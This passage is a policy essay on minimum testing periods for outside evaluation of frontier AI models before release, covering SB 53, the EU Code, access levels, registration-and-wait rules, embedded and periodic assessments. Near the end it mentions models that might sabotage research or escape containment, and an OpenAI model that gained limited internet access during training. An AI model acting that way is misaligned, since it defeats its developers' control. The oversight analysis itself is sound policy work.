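California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It sets several deadlines but no minimum testing period. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the model's release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply by reporting a one-day outside test or no outside involvement.

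The other deadlines are for reporting. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

SB 53 could still make a testing period binding indirectly. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework promised outside testers four weeks, California could fine it for releasing a model after two weeks. The developer could change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives a cautious company a way to commit itself to a testing period, but it doesn't hold a company to one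 that its framework doesn't include.

### Proposals for longer or earlier testing

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the first, evaluators can send inputs to the model, read its answers and reasoning, and receive basic information about it. The second adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and more detail on how the developer ran its own tests. The third adds full access to the model's internal workings. They suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, and the higher levels for large jumps in ability.

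They set a minimum of 20 business days for both of the first two levels, which makes their scheme less helpful on time than on access. They say evaluators at the first level have too little time to design their own tests and those at the second have longer windows, yet the minimum is the same. If 20 business days is enough to design new tests at the second level, it should be enough at the first.

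They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses because they have to rely on existing tools. Better access can make up for some of the missing time. A tester who can see the probability of each token needs fewer samples to get a reliable result, much as Jones and colleagues measured rare failures without waiting for them to occur. But extra information also takes time to read, so a developer that hands over hundreds of pages at the start of a three-day window doesn't help much.

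#### A minimum wait

Anna Wang has proposed a rule that would be easier to check. A developer would register a checkpoint and then wait at least X days before releasing it. This would fix one problem with the published windows, which start from different events, because every window would start at registration.

To enforce such a rule, an outsider would need to confirm that the released model is the registered one. For models whose files the developer distributes, the EU Code's documentation form suggests a secure hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. For a model that stays on the developer's own servers, an auditor would probably have to check.

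The difficult part is deciding which changes to the model restart the count of days. Suppose X is 20 business days and testers find a serious jailbreak on day 18. If the developer retrains the model and the count restarts, the release moves to day 38 at the earliest. That delay gives the developer a reason to leave the weakness unfixed or play down its severity. If no change restarts the count, a developer could register an early checkpoint, wait, and release a quite different model.

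Under the Code, if a developer's deliberate change to a model on the market requires an update to its report, the developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but it need not repeat earlier parts that are still appropriate. A minimum wait rule could similarly require a few days of repeated tests for a retrained checkpoint, mainly on refusals, which seem to change most late in training.

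#### Testing during training

Developers could also lengthen testing without delaying release by giving testers access earlier. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it planned to give outside assessors access to models during training. However, these assessors would study versions that the company may later change a great deal. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses a similar option, in which testers do most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model. A shorter check on the final version could then show which findings still hold, as the institute's later tests did for Opus 4.6.

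Assessors who work inside a company depend on its daily cooperation, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to shut assessors out during a review or stop them from following up a worrying result. The agreement may also need to limit what assessors can copy or take off the premises, but if the developer controls their notes and records too tightly, outsiders have less reason to trust the findings. Assessors who stay for years may grow too comfortable with the company, which is an argument for rotating them.

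#### Assessments on a calendar

METR favours periodic assessments that don't depend on a release date. It argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that employees, or the model itself, could cause serious harm while a model is in internal use, and that thieves could steal a model even if the company only stores it. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to evaluate those abilities earlier than the last days before release.

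Signatories to the EU Code promise to update their reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is similar to one they have already judged safe. They also promise lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute, and these need not follow the appendix with the 20-day figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends the idea of repeated assessment to a scale that runs from audits of limited length to continuous verification, and treats any assessment as valid only for a time.

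Periodic assessment alone would miss some models. Major models now come out less than three months apart, so if assessors came every three months, a developer could finish a model the week after one visit and release it before the next. Periodic assessment does cover models that a developer uses but hasn't released, which a pre-release testing window misses, so the two would work best together.

### The case for and against a fixed minimum

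The main argument for a minimum testing period is that developers have more power over the schedule than testers. A developer is under pressure from its launch date, customers and rivals, and a tester who needs another week can only ask for it. The tester may also need the same company's permission to test its next model. If both sides know the minimum months ahead, the developer can plan the launch around the tests. A minimum would also keep a cautious developer from losing ground to a hasty one, provided the rule covers both. The Code doesn't ensure this because companies can decline to sign it.

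The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, takes the opposite view in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Its members prefer to bring in outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This flexibility makes sense because tests of what a model can do and tests of its safeguards are useful at different stages. Rerunning a benchmark may take an afternoon, while a trial comparing people with and without a model's help can take weeks to organise, so a single number will be too long for some tests and too short for others. The best reply is to make 20 days the default and require developers to explain publicly why they gave less. Under that rule, the three working days for Opus 4.6 could have been acceptable if Anthropic had explained that UK AISI was repeating tests it had already built, but Anthropic would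 have needed a different explanation for Apollo.

There may also be too few testers. If a group has one team and gives each major model 20 business days (28 calendar days), two developers that each release a major model every 75 days would take up 56 of every 75 days. A third on the same schedule would raise the total to 84, more than the team has. A strict minimum could then force testers to skip some models. Governments and developers could pay for more teams, but experts in fields like virology are scarce, so the rule would also have to exempt modest updates.

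A longer wait can also delay safety improvements. GPT-6 Astra resisted known attacks on biology far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and another four weeks of testing would have left the public with the less resistant model for that long. Developers can reduce this risk by improving the filters around the old model in the meantime. OpenAI did something similar when it repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, without waiting for a new model. A rule could also exempt updates that fix a weakness and add no new abilities. Some delay would remain when better safeguards come only with a more capable model, but testers also have the most to examine in that case.

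The wait need not slow the pace of releases, because a developer can train its next model while testers examine the last one. The developer could still release a model every 75 days, each about four weeks later than without the wait. The delay mostly hurts users, who get each model a month late, and developers that lose a month of sales to rivals outside the rule.

A minimum testing period also doesn't guarantee that anyone is testing. A developer might open access on the first day, supply the necessary information on the tenth and keep the tester under a low rate limit throughout. Or the tester might be busy with another model. One person working full time for 20 business days has 160 hours, enough for the 100-hour jailbreak in Anthropic's bounty, but only if the person can use most of them. The period would have to start when access works and the developer has answered the tester's main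 questions, and the rule would have to cover compute and rate limits. Testers could publish the hours they worked. They could also have the right to finish early. Some would feel pressure to use it, so testers who finish early should give their reasons in public.

The hardest objection to delaying a release is that the company can meanwhile use its new model to write code and do research, including research on the model's successor. Four extra weeks would then widen the gap between what the company has and what the public and most outside researchers can study. *Beware delaying public deployment*, on the blog AI Futures Notes, warns against holding back a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. Some dangers also appear before any release window opens.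 The OpenAI model that gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026 did so during training.

A developer could reply that outsiders are at least examining the model during those weeks, and that releasing it sooner would add public risks to the internal ones. This is a good reply for a model that could help people build weapons, since public release would give many more people access to it. It is weaker for a model that might sabotage research or escape its containment, because such a model could do the most damage inside the company's own systems. For that kind of risk, the minimum testing period would have to come before the company uses the model widely, and nobody outside can see when that use begins. Assessors already inside the company during training could see it, which makes OpenAI's plan more valuable for these risks than a longer wait at the end.
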